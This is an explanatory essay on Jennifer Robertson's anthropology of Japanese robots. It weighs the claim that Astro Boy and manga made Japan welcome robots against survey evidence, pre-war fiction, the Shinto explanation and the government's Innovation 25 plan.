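# Jennifer Robertson on Astro Boy, manga and Japanese ideas about robots

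## Astro Boy and the claim that he made Japan welcome robots

Jennifer Robertson is an anthropologist of Japan. Around 2006 she began fieldwork on the country's robots, visiting laboratories and talking with roboticists, civil servants, company officials and consumers. She published a book on the subject, *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, in 2018. She writes mostly about humanoid robots, meaning real machines with somewhat human-like bodies, and about the hopes Japanese officials and engineers have for them.

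Other writers often trace those hopes to Japanese comics, or manga. According to this manga explanation, Japanese people accept robots because they grew up with friendly ones in comics and on television, especially Astro Boy.

### The character

The manga artist Tezuka Osamu first drew Astro Boy in 1951, as a side character in a serial called *Ambassador Atom*. Tezuka's editor thought readers liked the robot best and asked for a new series about him, on condition that he have feelings and cry, laugh and lose his temper over injustice. The series ran in the boys' magazine *Shōnen* from April 1952 to March 1968. Its Japanese title is *Tetsuwan Atomu*, and some English writers call the hero Mighty Atom. In 1963 Tezuka's own studio made the comic into Japan's first animated television series, which aired in weekly half-hour episodes.

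The story takes place in 2003. Dr Tenma, who runs the Ministry of Science, loses his son Tobio in a traffic accident and uses the ministry's resources to build Astro Boy, a robot that looks exactly like him. Tenma loves the robot as a son at first, but becomes irritated that it does not grow and sells it to a circus. His successor, Dr Ochanomizu, campaigns successfully for robots to have rights. Astro Boy goes free, and Ochanomizu builds him a pair of robot parents and a sister. Astro Boy then attends an ordinary primary school and uses his 100,000 horsepower to fight the villain of each episode.

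### The manga explanation at its strongest

Krebs (2006), in *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots*, quoted several people in Japan who held this view. Tachibana Takashi, a well-known science journalist, put it most bluntly, saying, "Thanks to Astro Boy, Japan has become one of the most robot-friendly nations". He added that Japanese workers had raised few objections when robots came into the factories. Amagai Satoshi, who ran the Sony subsidiary behind the robot dog Aibo, attributed his products' success to the positive picture of robots in manga and animation. Krebs, a historian of technology, agreed that nobody should underestimate the influence of these stories on Japanese robotics.

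Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) and Timothy Hornyak's *Loving the Machine* (2006) did much to spread the wider picture in English. Both are standard references for anyone who wants to put Astro Boy near the start of the story, although neither title is an argument about comics. Schodt also gave weight to employment practices and to the Shinto explanation, which holds that Japan's native religion sees vital forces in made things as well as in nature.

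There is a good case that Astro Boy made Japan welcome robots. Manga had enormous reach among both adults and children, and Krebs cites a figure of 38 percent of all Japanese printed matter in 2002. Astro Boy has classmates and homework, so a child would recognise his world. His powers come from technology, which the comics explain with diagrams of his insides, whereas many American superheroes have magic. The dates also fit, since a ten-year-old who read the series in 1955 was in his thirties when industrial robots spread through Japanese factories. Several leading roboticists name Astro Boy as their inspiration.

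Another argument contrasts Japan with the West, where audiences got Frankenstein's creature, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s, and its robots kill every human but one. Robertson herself drew a similar contrast in a 2010 article for The American Interest, setting Astro Boy against *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. But Šabanović, in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, cites historical work showing that popular images of the 1930s had threatening machines arriving in Japan from abroad. This counts against the idea that the Japanese have always liked robots, but it fits the manga explanation well, because a post-war comic could have changed people's minds.

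The explanation combines two claims, that Japanese people accept robots unusually well and that fiction brought this about. The second claim can be true only if the first is true.

### What surveys find

In 2005 Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues tested the first claim in a small study, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*. They surveyed 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese participants, most of them university students; the Chinese group lived in the Netherlands. Participants rated fourteen statements from 1 to 5, on scales measuring negative attitudes towards interacting with robots, the influence of robots on society, and robots that have emotions. The nationalities differed significantly only on the social influence scale, which includes worries about robots being bad for children. There the Japanese were more negative than the others, although the researchers had expected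 them to be the most enthusiastic about robots.

That study had only 96 participants, mostly students, which is too few to settle much. Two years later Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, reported on 467 people from seven countries. Here the Americans were the least negative. The Japanese came third on dealing with robots, with an average of 1.75 against 1.49 for the Americans and 2.10 for the Germans (lower is friendlier). They had the most negative average of all on robots with emotions, though only the gap with Germany was significant. The paper repeats the earlier conclusion that the Japanese worry about what robots will do to society, but its own averages give this little support. On the scale measuring that worry, the Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans and close to the Dutch. The researchers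 found about half their participants through online communities for Aibo fans, who like robots more than other people do. These fans made up 60 percent of the Japanese group but 38 percent of the German one, which may make the Japanese look friendlier to robots in that comparison. The share of fans does not explain why the Japanese were more negative than the Americans, whose group had about the same share.

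MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) conducted the most careful of the older studies, *Does Japan really have robot mania?* They emailed random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan took part. Since 95 percent of the Japanese respondents were men, the fair comparison is between the men in the two samples.

When asked to choose between robots and people on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the American men −2.23. On a scale of warmth towards robots from −5 to +5, the Japanese averaged 0.94 and the Americans 0.42. The Japanese were more favourable to robots, as expected, but the difference was small and both groups clearly preferred people.

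MacDorman and his co-authors suspected that respondents might give the answer their culture expects, so they added an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone sorts pictures and words using two keys. A person who sorts faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones is taken to have a more negative association with robots. Both faculties associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, and to the same degree. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans somewhat more strongly. The researchers concluded that the differences were too small to support the idea of a robot-loving society, but acknowledged that professors may not be representative of their compatriots.

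Across the whole sample, people who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them (1.53) than people with some familiarity (0.45). The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar were picturing the robots of popular culture, while some of their colleagues were picturing laboratory equipment. If that is right, a warm answer to a question about "robots" may reflect someone's feelings about Astro Boy and be a poor guide to how they would react to a real robot in the kitchen.

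The older work is nearly twenty years old, and people in every country have since met more robots. The largest recent survey gives the first claim better support. Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports answers from 9,000 adults in nine countries, collected in October and November 2025. In Japan, 35 percent said they felt worried something might go wrong when they thought about robots, the second-lowest figure after South Korea's 29 percent. The figure was 44 percent in Germany, 45 in the United States and 52 in Britain. Hexagon sells measurement and automation technology and paid for the survey, so its interpretation should be treated with caution, but that is hardly a reason to discard the numbers. The company argues that people worry less where they see more robots. Its figures fit this only loosely, since Chinese adults were the most likely to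 have seen or used a robot, at 75 percent, yet 44 percent of them were worried.

People who worry little about robots in general may still worry about a particular one. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan the same picture of a cleaning robot about a metre high, described an encounter with it, and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. On a seven-point scale, the Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44, a small but statistically significant gap. The Japanese participants reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and felt more physically threatened (3.27 against 2.52), although they also expected to enjoy the robot slightly more. The study tested only one robot in one scenario, and participants in both countries accepted it readily. Still, within months of each other, Hexagon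 found the Germans more worried and Zeng and colleagues found the Japanese more worried.

Japan does not come first in two commercial surveys of narrower groups either. GFU's *Binary hearts* (2025) surveyed about 4,200 owners of household robots in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. One of its headline results is that emotional bonds with the machines appear stronger in Western cultures. Nearly half of those owners had a robot vacuum cleaner or mop in mind, so the results don't bear closely on humanoid robots. QNX's *The Age of the Robot* (2025), which covered businesses, found that Japanese firms were the least likely to trust robots to work with minimal oversight, at 63 percent, compared with 74 percent in North America and 92 percent in China.

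In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) describe a great deal of confusion in this literature. The confusion is understandable, because how Japan compares with other countries depends on the question, the robot and the respondents. At most, the surveys support the claim that Japanese adults may worry less than many others about robots in the abstract. They do not show that Japan is uniquely at ease with robots.

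### Robots or foreigners

In her 2010 article, Robertson wrote that Japan led the world in accepting humanoid household robots. Part of her evidence was data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry indicating that elderly Japanese wanted their own children to look after them and, failing that, preferred a robot to a foreign carer. In 2014 she wrote more broadly that nationwide surveys suggested Japanese citizens were more comfortable sharing homes and workplaces with robots than with foreign caretakers and migrant workers.

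A preference of this sort is a ranking, not a measure of how much anyone likes the things ranked. An eighty-year-old who dreads being held by a robot, but dreads a foreign carer who speaks halting Japanese a little more, counts as preferring robots. So does one who is fond of robots and indifferent to foreigners. To tell the two cases apart, a survey would have to include a question about robots on their own, or offer a Japanese carer from outside the family as a further choice.

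Robertson wrote in The American Interest in 2010 that many Japanese, especially elderly people and conservative politicians, prefer robots to foreign workers because robots bring no cultural differences and, unlike workers from East Asia, no memories of the war. Her explanation rests on attitudes to immigration and doesn't depend on affection for robots or the influence of comic books.

When people can choose any human carer, few choose a robot. In the same nine-country study, Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports that 71 percent of adults want a human to look after the sick, the elderly or children, and 12 percent would choose a robot, the lowest share for any task on the list. Those figures pool all nine countries. For Japan, Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes older people, families and care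 workers as broadly open to home-care robots, provided their privacy and safety are guaranteed and they can trust the machine, conditions that suggest caution more than enthusiasm.

### What happens in the comics

Some real difference may remain, at least in how much people worry. The second claim is that friendly robots in fiction caused it, and the obvious way to check is to read the stories.

Astro Boy is friendly, but many humans in his stories are hostile to robots. New Savanna's *The Robot as Subaltern* (2023), an essay on the series, finds tension between humans and robots in most, if not all, episodes. Classmates tease and bully Astro Boy, who has to put up with it because robots may not harm humans. In "Robot Land", the owner of a cheerful theme park keeps robot slaves underground to make weapons. In "The Death Balloon", a criminal working for an anti-robot mayoral candidate releases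 exploding balloons that look like Astro Boy. Another robot performs all of an actor's stunts and spends the rest of his time locked in a case. Krebs describes two more stories. In one, voters elect a robot president and a human faction tries to seize power. In the other, humans threaten to plunge the country into chaos over a single day off for machines.

Tezuka said that this was deliberate. In 1967 he wrote in the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* that he had never intended a tale about "a glorious scientific civilization" in the twenty-first century. Schodt quotes the statement in *The Astro Boy Essays* (2007), in a passage that New Savanna reproduces. According to Schodt's summary of the rest, the real subject was the "chasmic misunderstandings" that might arise between humans and robots. Tezuka traced the idea to the end of the war, when a group of American soldiers beat him because he could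 not make himself understood in English. On that account the robots at least partly represent a people under occupation, and a reader could understand the story's point without forming any opinion about machines.

A defender of the manga explanation could fairly reply that the stories make readers sympathize with Astro Boy and the other robots. The bigots and slave-owners are human, and the robots usually win their rights in the end. Krebs, who describes the conflicts in detail, still calls Tezuka's picture of the future optimistic and finds its attitude to technology uncritical. Years of sympathy with a mistreated robot might well make a child like robots in general more.

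That is possible, but it is a weaker and stranger claim than Tachibana's. The sympathy is for a boy who has feelings and is mistreated by other people, which has never been true of a robot on sale. Western fiction has the same kind of sympathetic robot. Okumura (2014), in *The Meaning of Robots*, points to Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man*, about a robot's humanity, and considers the laws that bind robots in *Astro Boy* harsher than Asimov's. American children also watched *Astro Boy* in the 1960s, almost as soon as Japanese children did. By 1981, according to a count Krebs takes from Schodt, 73 percent of Japanese robot stories were about giant machines under human control, which are more like weapons than companions.

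A proper test of the second claim would compare people who grew up on such stories with people who did not. The closest evidence is a by-product of work by MacDorman and colleagues, who counted each person's experiences with robots, including robot stories and comics read and programmes watched in the past year, along with exhibitions attended and robots built. This count correlated with preferring robots to people at 0.15 in Japan and 0.13 in the United States. The correlations are practically the same in both countries and account for about 2 percent of the variation in preference, and people who already like robots presumably read more about them. The results show no sign of an early effect of Astro Boy, but they cannot rule one out, because the count mixes comics with other experiences and does not measure childhood exposure.

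Even the factory workers in Tachibana's example had a more immediate reason than Astro Boy to accept robots. Krebs, following Schodt, notes that large Japanese firms in the 1980s offered lifetime employment, that the unions cooperated, and that labour was scarce. A worker whose job went to a robot could expect to stay with the company and often to move to more skilled work, so he had little reason to object.

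## What Robertson says about fictional robots and Japanese culture

Robertson spent part of her childhood in Tokyo and was a fan of *Astro Boy*. Two reviews of her 2018 book, Métraux's *Jennifer Robertson, Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2019) and Abaza's *Jennifer Robertson, 'Robo Sapiens Japanicus'*, describe how it opens with her memories of that cartoon and of *Gigantor*, in which a robot grows attached to a ten-year-old boy.

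Her view of how such stories affected Japan is less clear. In 2010 she counted friendly fictional robots among the cultural reasons for Japan's good opinion of real ones, and she does not argue that Astro Boy had no effect. But much of her later writing weakens the manga explanation without directly challenging it.

### Fictional robots and real ones

In a July 2018 column for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, Robertson wrote that a major task of her book was to call attention to the gap between actual robots and those in comics, novels and films. She described actual robots as complex machines, but "clumsy, slow, and underwhelming" beside the fictional ones. Most were prototypes, and people met them only under controlled conditions, in places such as laboratories, showrooms, department stores and a few closely monitored nursing homes. She complained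 that it took a concerted effort to dispel the impression that Tokyo commuters share the pavement with humanoids.

Two years later, in *No Place for Robots*, Robertson (2020) added that the successful robots did not look like people. The most successful therapy robot was Paro, modelled on a baby seal, and the most successful household robots were appliances such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

The humanoid robot Wakamaru is a good example of the gap. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries designed it as a household companion and named it after a samurai hero. Robertson (2016) reports in *An Oscar for Wakamaru* that the company sold a hundred of them in the autumn of 2005, at about $14,000 each, and closed most of its robotics division in 2009. In 2008 the playwright Hirata Oriza cast two Wakamarus as servants in a play about a human couple. The play lasts twenty minutes, the same as the robots' battery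 life. Abaza notes that the cover of Robertson's book shows several Wakamarus in a cage at Osaka University, waiting to go to a recycling centre.

Robertson had been less sceptical in 2010. In an article for The American Interest that year, she referred to the "increasing ubiquity of lifelike humanoid robots" and said that each Japanese household was likely to own at least one robot by 2016. In a 2018 interview about the book, she told White that roboticists and the anthropologists who study them must guard against hype.

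In her 2018 column, Robertson also gives her clearest warning about national character, writing that she had been careful not to feed the stereotype of the Japanese as obsessed with gadgets and "culturally prone to desiring robot companions over human ones". This counts against the claim that Japanese people accept robots unusually well, but much less against the claim that fiction is the reason. If hardly anyone has lived with a humanoid robot, any warmth people feel towards such robots must come from somewhere else, and stories are an obvious candidate. Astro Boy could have greatly shaped Japan's robot imaginary, meaning the shared pictures and stories through which a society thinks about robots. But the fact that people like those pictures doesn't mean they would accept a slow and expensive machine in their homes.

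### Japanese robots before Astro Boy

Robertson's chronology counts more directly against the manga explanation. In 2020 she wrote that the Tokyo production of Čapek's *R.U.R.* in 1924 started a Japanese fascination with robots, and that the dominant view of them since the 1920s "has been very positive". She held this view despite the play's plot and the evil robots in Japanese science fiction. If she is right, Japan had liked robots for about 25 years before Tezuka drew Astro Boy, so the character cannot be where that liking began. She does not draw this conclusion in the passage.

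There is good evidence of Japan's fascination with robots. Robertson's 2016 essay records that a Japanese translation of *R.U.R.* came out in 1923, and that the left-wing director Hijikata Yoshi staged the play the next year as *Artificial Human*. Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* reached Tokyo in 1929 and drew enthusiastic audiences. By 1932, exhibiting robots in department stores and public halls was fashionable. That February, the Takarazuka Revue, an all-female theatre company, mocked the fashion in a comedy called *The Robot's Playful Joke*, in which one such robot turns out to be a human in costume.

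People can be fascinated by robots that frighten them, so fascination doesn't prove affection. The robot in *Metropolis* is the evil double of a good woman, and Robertson writes that this double influenced how Japanese writers and artists of the time pictured robots. The robot on the cover of the Takarazuka script also looks like the double.

Japan had at least one friendly robot in those years. In 1928 the biologist Nishimura Makoto presented Gakutensoku, an artificial human that Robertson's book treats as a forerunner of today's robots. Yulia Frumer, a historian of technology, discusses it in a 2018 article on humanoid robots in Japan. She argues that Japanese robot builders, from Nishimura onwards, noticed which features frightened people, removed them, and added cues that their society valued. On her account the builders had to work for the public's affection, which suggests that the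 Japanese were not initially at ease with robots.

The historian Kenji Ito looked at the fiction. Ito (2010), in *Vor Astro Boy*, found that Japanese robots before the war differed little from the European ones in *R.U.R.* and *Metropolis*. Most were machines with little or no intelligence, and the clever ones tended to be artificial organisms. Three of his four main examples come from Unno Jūza, often regarded as the founder of Japanese science fiction:

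- In a story of 1937, a scientist makes a girl called Annette out of artificial tissue. She and others like her seem independent enough to replace humanity one day.
- In *Artificial Human Mister F* (1939), a Russian scientist builds a copy of a Japanese boy and brings it to Japan for secret operations. It has no personality, and it runs amok when it breaks.
- *Earth Fortress* (1940–41) has Princess Olga, a brilliant assistant with vacuum tubes and an "electric brain". She is on the hero's side but cannot form friendships.

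The fourth example is a comic by Sakamoto Gajō that ran from 1934 to 1936. Its hero, Tankurō, is a black ball with eight holes. His head and limbs come out of the holes, and so does a sword or a propeller when he needs one. He is funny and good-natured. Ito is not certain whether he is a robot or a man inside a tank.

The portrayal of robots changed after the war. Ito read the children's comics published during the American occupation of 1945 to 1952, many of which survive because the censors collected them. Villains still owned robots, but the heroes often captured them and turned them against their makers. More robots appeared as helpers and friends, and more had leading roles.

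Ito gives most weight to *Putchaa in Wonderland*, which Yokoi Fukujirō began in 1946 and whose sequel ended in January 1949. In it, a scientist builds a robot boy named Perii for a woman who has lost her child in a train accident. Perii looks completely human but has, by mistake, 100,000 horsepower. His maker has given him only good values, so he can do no wrong. Astro Boy, who also replaces a dead child and has the same horsepower, appeared two years after the sequel ended.

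Ito attributes this change to Japan's defeat in the war. Many Japanese believed that they had lost because their science was inferior, and the atomic bomb seemed to prove it. They came to expect almost anything of science, especially atomic energy, so a thinking robot no longer seemed absurd. Astro Boy's Japanese name, Atomu, is the word "atom". In Ito's account, Tezuka's comic succeeded partly because it expressed a mood that already existed. But Ito accepts that fiction can later influence reality by giving engineers something to aim at, and he cites Astro Boy as an example.

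Tezuka wrote about hostile robots before he created Astro Boy. In his *Metropolis* (1949), which borrowed the title of Lang's film but not its plot, an artificial being called Mitchii feels betrayed by humans and leads a robot revolt against them. Milthorpe (2025), in *Tezuka's literary robot*, traces Astro Boy to two older sources. In Milthorpe's account, Tezuka took the theme of technology that acts for itself from Unno's novels, which had tied it to nationalism and to the use of robots as instruments. He then reinterpreted it through the humanism of *R.U.R.*, Čapek's play in which robots kill humans.

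Ito's four kinds of character, three of them from one writer, cannot establish what the public thought in 1935, and some of the post-war comics may be reprints of older ones. In *Before Astroboy*, a summary of related work, Ito said that he was looking for important ideas in little-known works, not trying to describe the dominant ones. But Robertson's claim is about the dominant view, and a popular play, a film and a craze for exhibitions do not show that this view was "very positive". The literary scholar Miri Nakamura has written about horror and machines in the same period. The safer conclusion is that Japan was very interested in robots from the 1920s and that its fiction portrayed them much more favourably after 1945.

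That conclusion fits the manga explanation better than Robertson's chronology does, because it dates the comics and the change of attitude to about the same time. But Astro Boy was not the first friendly robot boy in Japanese comics, and he and Perii may both have come from the post-war faith in science.

### Robot laws and robot families

In 2016, Robertson also wrote about what the stories teach. She reads them as more about family and gender than about machines.

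Robertson starts with the laws that fictional robots must obey. Under Isaac Asimov's three laws, from the early 1940s, a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless this would cause harm, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the other laws. Tezuka devised ten laws for Astro Boy's world. Robertson calls Asimov's laws universal and abstract and says they stress how exceptional humans are, whereas Tezuka's are more about humans and robots living together in a conventional family. She quotes Tezuka's sixth law, "Male and female robots shall never change roles", and his seventh, which forbids robots to change their appearance or take on another identity without permission. She observes that the seventh would seem to allow a change of gender with permission.

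Asimov's laws could apply to a robot of any shape, including a factory arm, but Tezuka's sixth law makes sense only for robots that have a sex and a role tied to it. A Meiji University column mentions a similar argument, that Asimov's robots exist only to serve people while Astro Boy goes to school like any other child.

Tezuka may not have approved of his own robot laws, since they keep causing injustice in his stories. Okumura describes a version with thirteen articles. The first says that robots are born to make humans happy. Another gives them the right to live in freedom and equality, so far as this fits that purpose. A robot that leaves the country without permission faces an indefinite cut in its energy supply, or dismantling. Okumura thinks that many of the plots arise from the contradiction between the robots' evident personalities and their legal position.

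The rule against changing roles might be an exception, a convention Tezuka took for granted. Yet he was drawn to characters who break it. Mitchii can change sex, and the heroine of *Princess Knight* (1953) grows up as a prince because the royal couple need a male heir. Robertson points out that she switches between male and female dress several times and still ends the story as a married woman.

Robertson bases her argument about families on two characters. Astro Boy's builder rejects him, but he receives a robot family of his own. Doraemon, a blue and white robot cat, is the hero of a comic that ran from 1969 to 1996. He travels back two hundred years to improve the future of a boy named Nobita and his family, who take him in. Robertson concludes that the stories present the conventional family as the right place for a robot, and that the robots in turn reinforce the ie, the traditional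 Japanese household, which is headed by a man and continues from one generation to the next.

The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second needs more support. Robertson's summary describes a couple with a child and a robot cat, which is a nuclear family, and mentions no male head passing the household on to an heir. *Astro Boy* also hardly promotes paternal authority, given how badly Dr Tenma treats his robot son.

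Robertson's evidence from outside the comics is stronger. In Japan only nationals can have a koseki, the official family register. The Society for East Asian Anthropology column reports that Paro, the robot seal, received one in 2010 that named its inventor as its father. According to Shibe and Tebble's review of her book, *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Astro Boy and Doraemon also have registers, while Korean residents whose families have lived in Japan for generations are refused one. Robertson admits that Paro's register was a gimmick, but she still takes it as a sign that what matters for living with robots in Japan is the kind of bond people form with them, and that this bond is modeled on the ie, the traditional household.

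Robertson's argument doesn't depend on the comics having made anyone like robots. She reads them as conservative stories about families that include robots. She has no general objection to the idea that a comic can change public opinion, since, according to Abaza, she writes in her book that Astro Boy played a key part in giving post-war Japan a positive image of nuclear energy.

### Shinto and its critics

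Robertson comes closest to the popular explanation in her 2010 article in The American Interest. She wrote that Japan looked favourably on the merging of humans and machines above all because of its low birth rate. But she added that cultural factors "beneath all this" made the Japanese see robots as benign living things.

Robertson gave the most weight to Shinto, in which, she said, vital forces called kami are present even in dolls, cars and robots. She also discussed *inochi*, the Japanese word for life, which can mean a power that passes down the generations, the time between birth and death, or the most essential quality of a thing, including a man-made one. In that last sense, she argued, a robot is alive and belongs to the natural world.

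Robertson next discussed the mechanical dolls of the seventeenth century, which carried tea to guests, and the puppet theatre, where three people work each main doll in full view of the audience. She acknowledged that historians of robotics tend to see the mechanical dolls as entertainment with no essential link to science. She then turned to Astro Boy, writing that Japanese roboticists "claim legitimacy and inspiration" from the many friendly robots in popular culture. This careful wording describes how engineers justify their work, which is a weaker claim than saying that comics made the public like robots.

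In an interview with Tamari the same year, she contrasted "animistic" Japan with "monotheistic" North America and Europe, where people were less likely to embrace robots as living beings and possible family members. She grouped Korea and China with Japan, which is awkward for an explanation based on a Japanese religion.

Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, found Robertson's passage on Shinto almost word for word in her articles from 2007, 2010 and 2014. Her 2018 book seems to keep the idea. On the pages Abaza cites, robots can be living things in a Shinto universe, and an early roboticist calls artificial humans "nature's grandchildren". So although Robertson took great care in the book to avoid one stereotype about Japanese culture, she still relies on a broad claim about it. Shibe and Tebble, who admire the book, similarly complain that she sometimes generalises about "the Japanese" and how "they"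 see the world.

Frumer made the sharpest objection, in the notes to her 2018 article. She wrote that she was "particularly saddened" to find the Shinto explanation in Robertson's work, which she otherwise praised as thorough and insightful, and she cited the new book along with two of the earlier articles. Her reasons were these:

- She had found no reference to this kind of animism in the writings of Japanese roboticists, though she had found many to Buddhist metaphysics.
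- The roboticists she interviewed dismissed the connection with Shinto as populist nonsense. She named two, both in 2017: Mori Masahiro, who proposed the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot becomes eerie when it looks almost human, and Ishiguro Hiroshi, who builds androids that look like particular people.
- Jolyon Thomas, a scholar of Japanese religion, told her that nothing in Shinto practice suggests that robots are animate, and that a Shinto priest would probably not even understand the question.

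Ishiguro, she added, shuddered when she used the word "culture", because he disliked what people tend to assume when they talk about Japanese culture.

The views of two famous engineers don't establish what the Japanese public thinks, or even what other engineers in their field think. Some people in Japanese robotics mention Shinto spirits when they explain why they are comfortable with artificial beings. Robertson's claim was also about the public, who might have habits of thought that they would never call Shinto. But that would make the claim very hard to test, and she offers no evidence in her 2010 article that people who hold Shinto beliefs are any fonder of robots than other people. Frumer's third point is the most damaging because it concerns Shinto itself.

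Gygi also disputes the history. Scholars know very little about early Shinto, and he traces the picture of an ancient, peaceful nature religion to a group of Japanese intellectuals writing from the 1970s to the 1990s. He points out that many factories held ceremonies to consecrate their robots in the early 1980s, but dropped the ceremonies as robots became more common. If workers had believed the robots were alive, it is hard to see why having more of them would have changed their minds. Ito notes that European children's stories are just as full of living objects as Japanese ones, and that Tezuka knew *Pinocchio*.

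Robertson does not appear to have answered Frumer in print. The closest she has come to changing her view is in the interview with White, where she said that roboticists' spiritual outlooks, including Shinto and Buddhism, do not seem to affect how they collaborate in the laboratory. That remark is only about colleagues working together, so it does not change her account of the wider public.

Gygi argues that the idea of an ancient animism underlying modern technology repeats the Japanese government's attempt to brand the country as a robot kingdom. This is his most uncomfortable charge for Robertson, because she is one of the harshest critics of the government's plans for robots. If Gygi is right, her remarks on Shinto have helped to advertise those plans.

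## How government and companies picture life with robots

Robertson's main explanation for Japan's enthusiasm for robots begins with their cost. She told White that robots are complex and very expensive, so their makers depend on money from the state and large companies. The robots therefore tend to reflect these funders' values, which she described as conservative.

That argument would apply in any country. In her 2018 column for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson made the same point about Jibo, an American "family robot" whose advertisements showed it in prosperous white homes. She attributes Japan's particular interest in home robots to its ageing population, its resistance to immigration and its expectations of women.

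Robertson wrote in The American Interest in 2010 that just over 21 percent of Japanese people were then over 65, and that forecasters expected the share to pass 40 percent by 2050. According to one estimate she cited, Japan would have needed more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force at its 1995 size. Politicians discouraged immigration and preferred robots. Ten years later, in *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan*, she told Huang that this continued a choice made after the war, when Japan decided against guest workers and its car factories turned to automation.

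Robertson argued in 2010 that Japan could also have made better use of women. Only 49 percent of women were in the labour force in 2006, down from 55 percent in 1965. But many commentators blamed women for the low birth rate, and saw robots as a way to raise it without changing women's position in society. They reasoned that women would have time for more children if a robot did the housework and looked after the children and the in-laws.

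### A day with the Inobe family

Robertson's main example is Innovation 25, the government's 2007 plan for Japan in 2025. Three days after forming his first cabinet in September 2006, Prime Minister Abe Shinzō asked his innovation minister, Takaichi Sanae, for a long-term strategy. The Innovation 25 Strategy Council, a group of seven experts, delivered its *Innovation 25 Interim Report* (2007) the following February. After a preface by Takaichi, the report opens with an eleven-page story, "A Day in the Inobe Family", set on 5 February 2025. The story also came out as a graphic book in 2007.

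The household has seven members:

- Ichirō, 77, used to run a small company. He now teaches manufacturing in local schools and a university for about fifteen hours a week.
- Masako, 74, kept the company's accounts and now arranges flowers and volunteers. She developed Alzheimer's disease ten years ago, but medicine keeps it under control.
- Naoyuki, 50, runs a fast-growing start-up, his second.
- Yumiko, 51, his wife, works from home for an interiors company.
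- Daiki, 22, is at university.
- Misaki, 17, is on a school exchange in Beijing.
- Inobē, 5, is a robot the size of a primary school child. The list of characters describes it as "younger brother?", with the question mark.

Naoyuki named the robot after *inobēshon*, the Japanese word for innovation, and the family's surname is the same pun.

Yumiko finishes work at five o'clock and asks Inobē about the cleaning, the messages and the bath. Inobē replies that it has cleaned everywhere except Mama's workroom, that Grandma should be home any minute and Papa at seven, and that it will get the bath ready at about six. It works with the other household appliances, including cleaning robots, and with the car. It also connects to Masako's wearable device and a self-driving shopping trolley, so it can chat with people while they are out.

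The Japanese state has written its own story about a friendly robot, called Inobē. It lives with a human family, as Doraemon does, and calls the parents Mama and Papa. Unlike Astro Boy, it meets no bullies, and nobody in the story wonders whether it should have rights. If stories have shaped how Japanese people think about robots, official stories written to win support for a policy may have done so too.

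### Innovation or renovation

In a 2007 article quoted by Animation Studies, Robertson argued that the plan used robots to reinforce old values, such as "the patriarchal extended family and sociopolitical conservatism". In her 2018 book, according to Métraux, she suggested that "Renovation 25" would be a more accurate title. In a column that year, she called the general approach retro-tech, meaning using advanced technology to preserve or restore traditional social arrangements.

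Robertson reads the Inobes as a traditional ie, with three generations under one roof. Their robots take over the housework and the care of children and the elderly. This lets the wife stay at home and keep her career by telecommuting, and makes her more willing to have children and live with her in-laws.

Robertson uses the phrase "wartime ideologies" in the passage that Métraux quotes, but reviewers have described her argument in stronger terms. Shibe and Tebble write that she finds similarities between the plan and wartime right-wing propaganda, and Kovacic, in *An Anthropology of the Japanese Robot*, refers to the plan's "propaganda strips".

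The official papers support Robertson on one important point. A Cabinet Office list of technologies Japan would need includes one "helper robot" per household, to clean, do laundry, look after the garden and nurse the sick. The robot is listed under childbirth, childcare support and work-life balance. In the story, too, it is Yumiko who checks on the cleaning and the bath, and she has asked her mother-in-law to buy the food for dinner.

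Other details of the story fit Robertson's reading badly. Yumiko credits family policies that began in earnest around the time Daiki was born with allowing her to raise two children and have a full career. She took parental leave and worked from home, and the family lived in a tower block at a time when large housing developments had to include nurseries. She gives the robot no credit. The present Inobē arrived when Misaki was about twelve, and the story does not show it looking after a child or nursing anyone. Three adults, including Naoyuki, take turns to cook. Ichirō handed his company to a young employee with a doctorate in engineering, although an ie would normally try to keep a business in the family.

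According to Shibe and Tebble, Robertson criticises the government for promoting robots while neglecting day-care centres. That may be a fair criticism of the government's record, but the story includes a promise of nurseries.

Robertson's point about immigration is more convincing. About half the students and staff at Daiki's university are foreign, and the family chats with Misaki's Chinese friends on a large screen. But the foreigners in the story are all students, academics or friends, and none is a carer or factory worker.

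Robertson also makes robots more central to Innovation 25 than they were. In 2018 she called it a blueprint for the "robotization" of Japan. In *Interim report of "Innovation 25"*, Kurokawa, who chaired the council, listed investment in young people, university reform and the environment as the most urgent priorities. In the final version, *Long-term Strategic Guidelines "Innovation 25"* (2007), the Government of Japan warned that growth would slow unless productivity rose or more women and older people who wanted to work could do so. It also listed Japan's "closed nature" among the country's weaknesses.

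Robertson argued in 2007 that the state treated population decline as a biotechnological problem with a biotechnological solution. Takaichi took nearly the opposite view in her preface, writing that science and technology alone would not make Japan's problems disappear. She mentioned elderly couples who die together because they are poor or exhausted by caring for each other. She thought new care equipment would not help such people unless society made sure it reached them.

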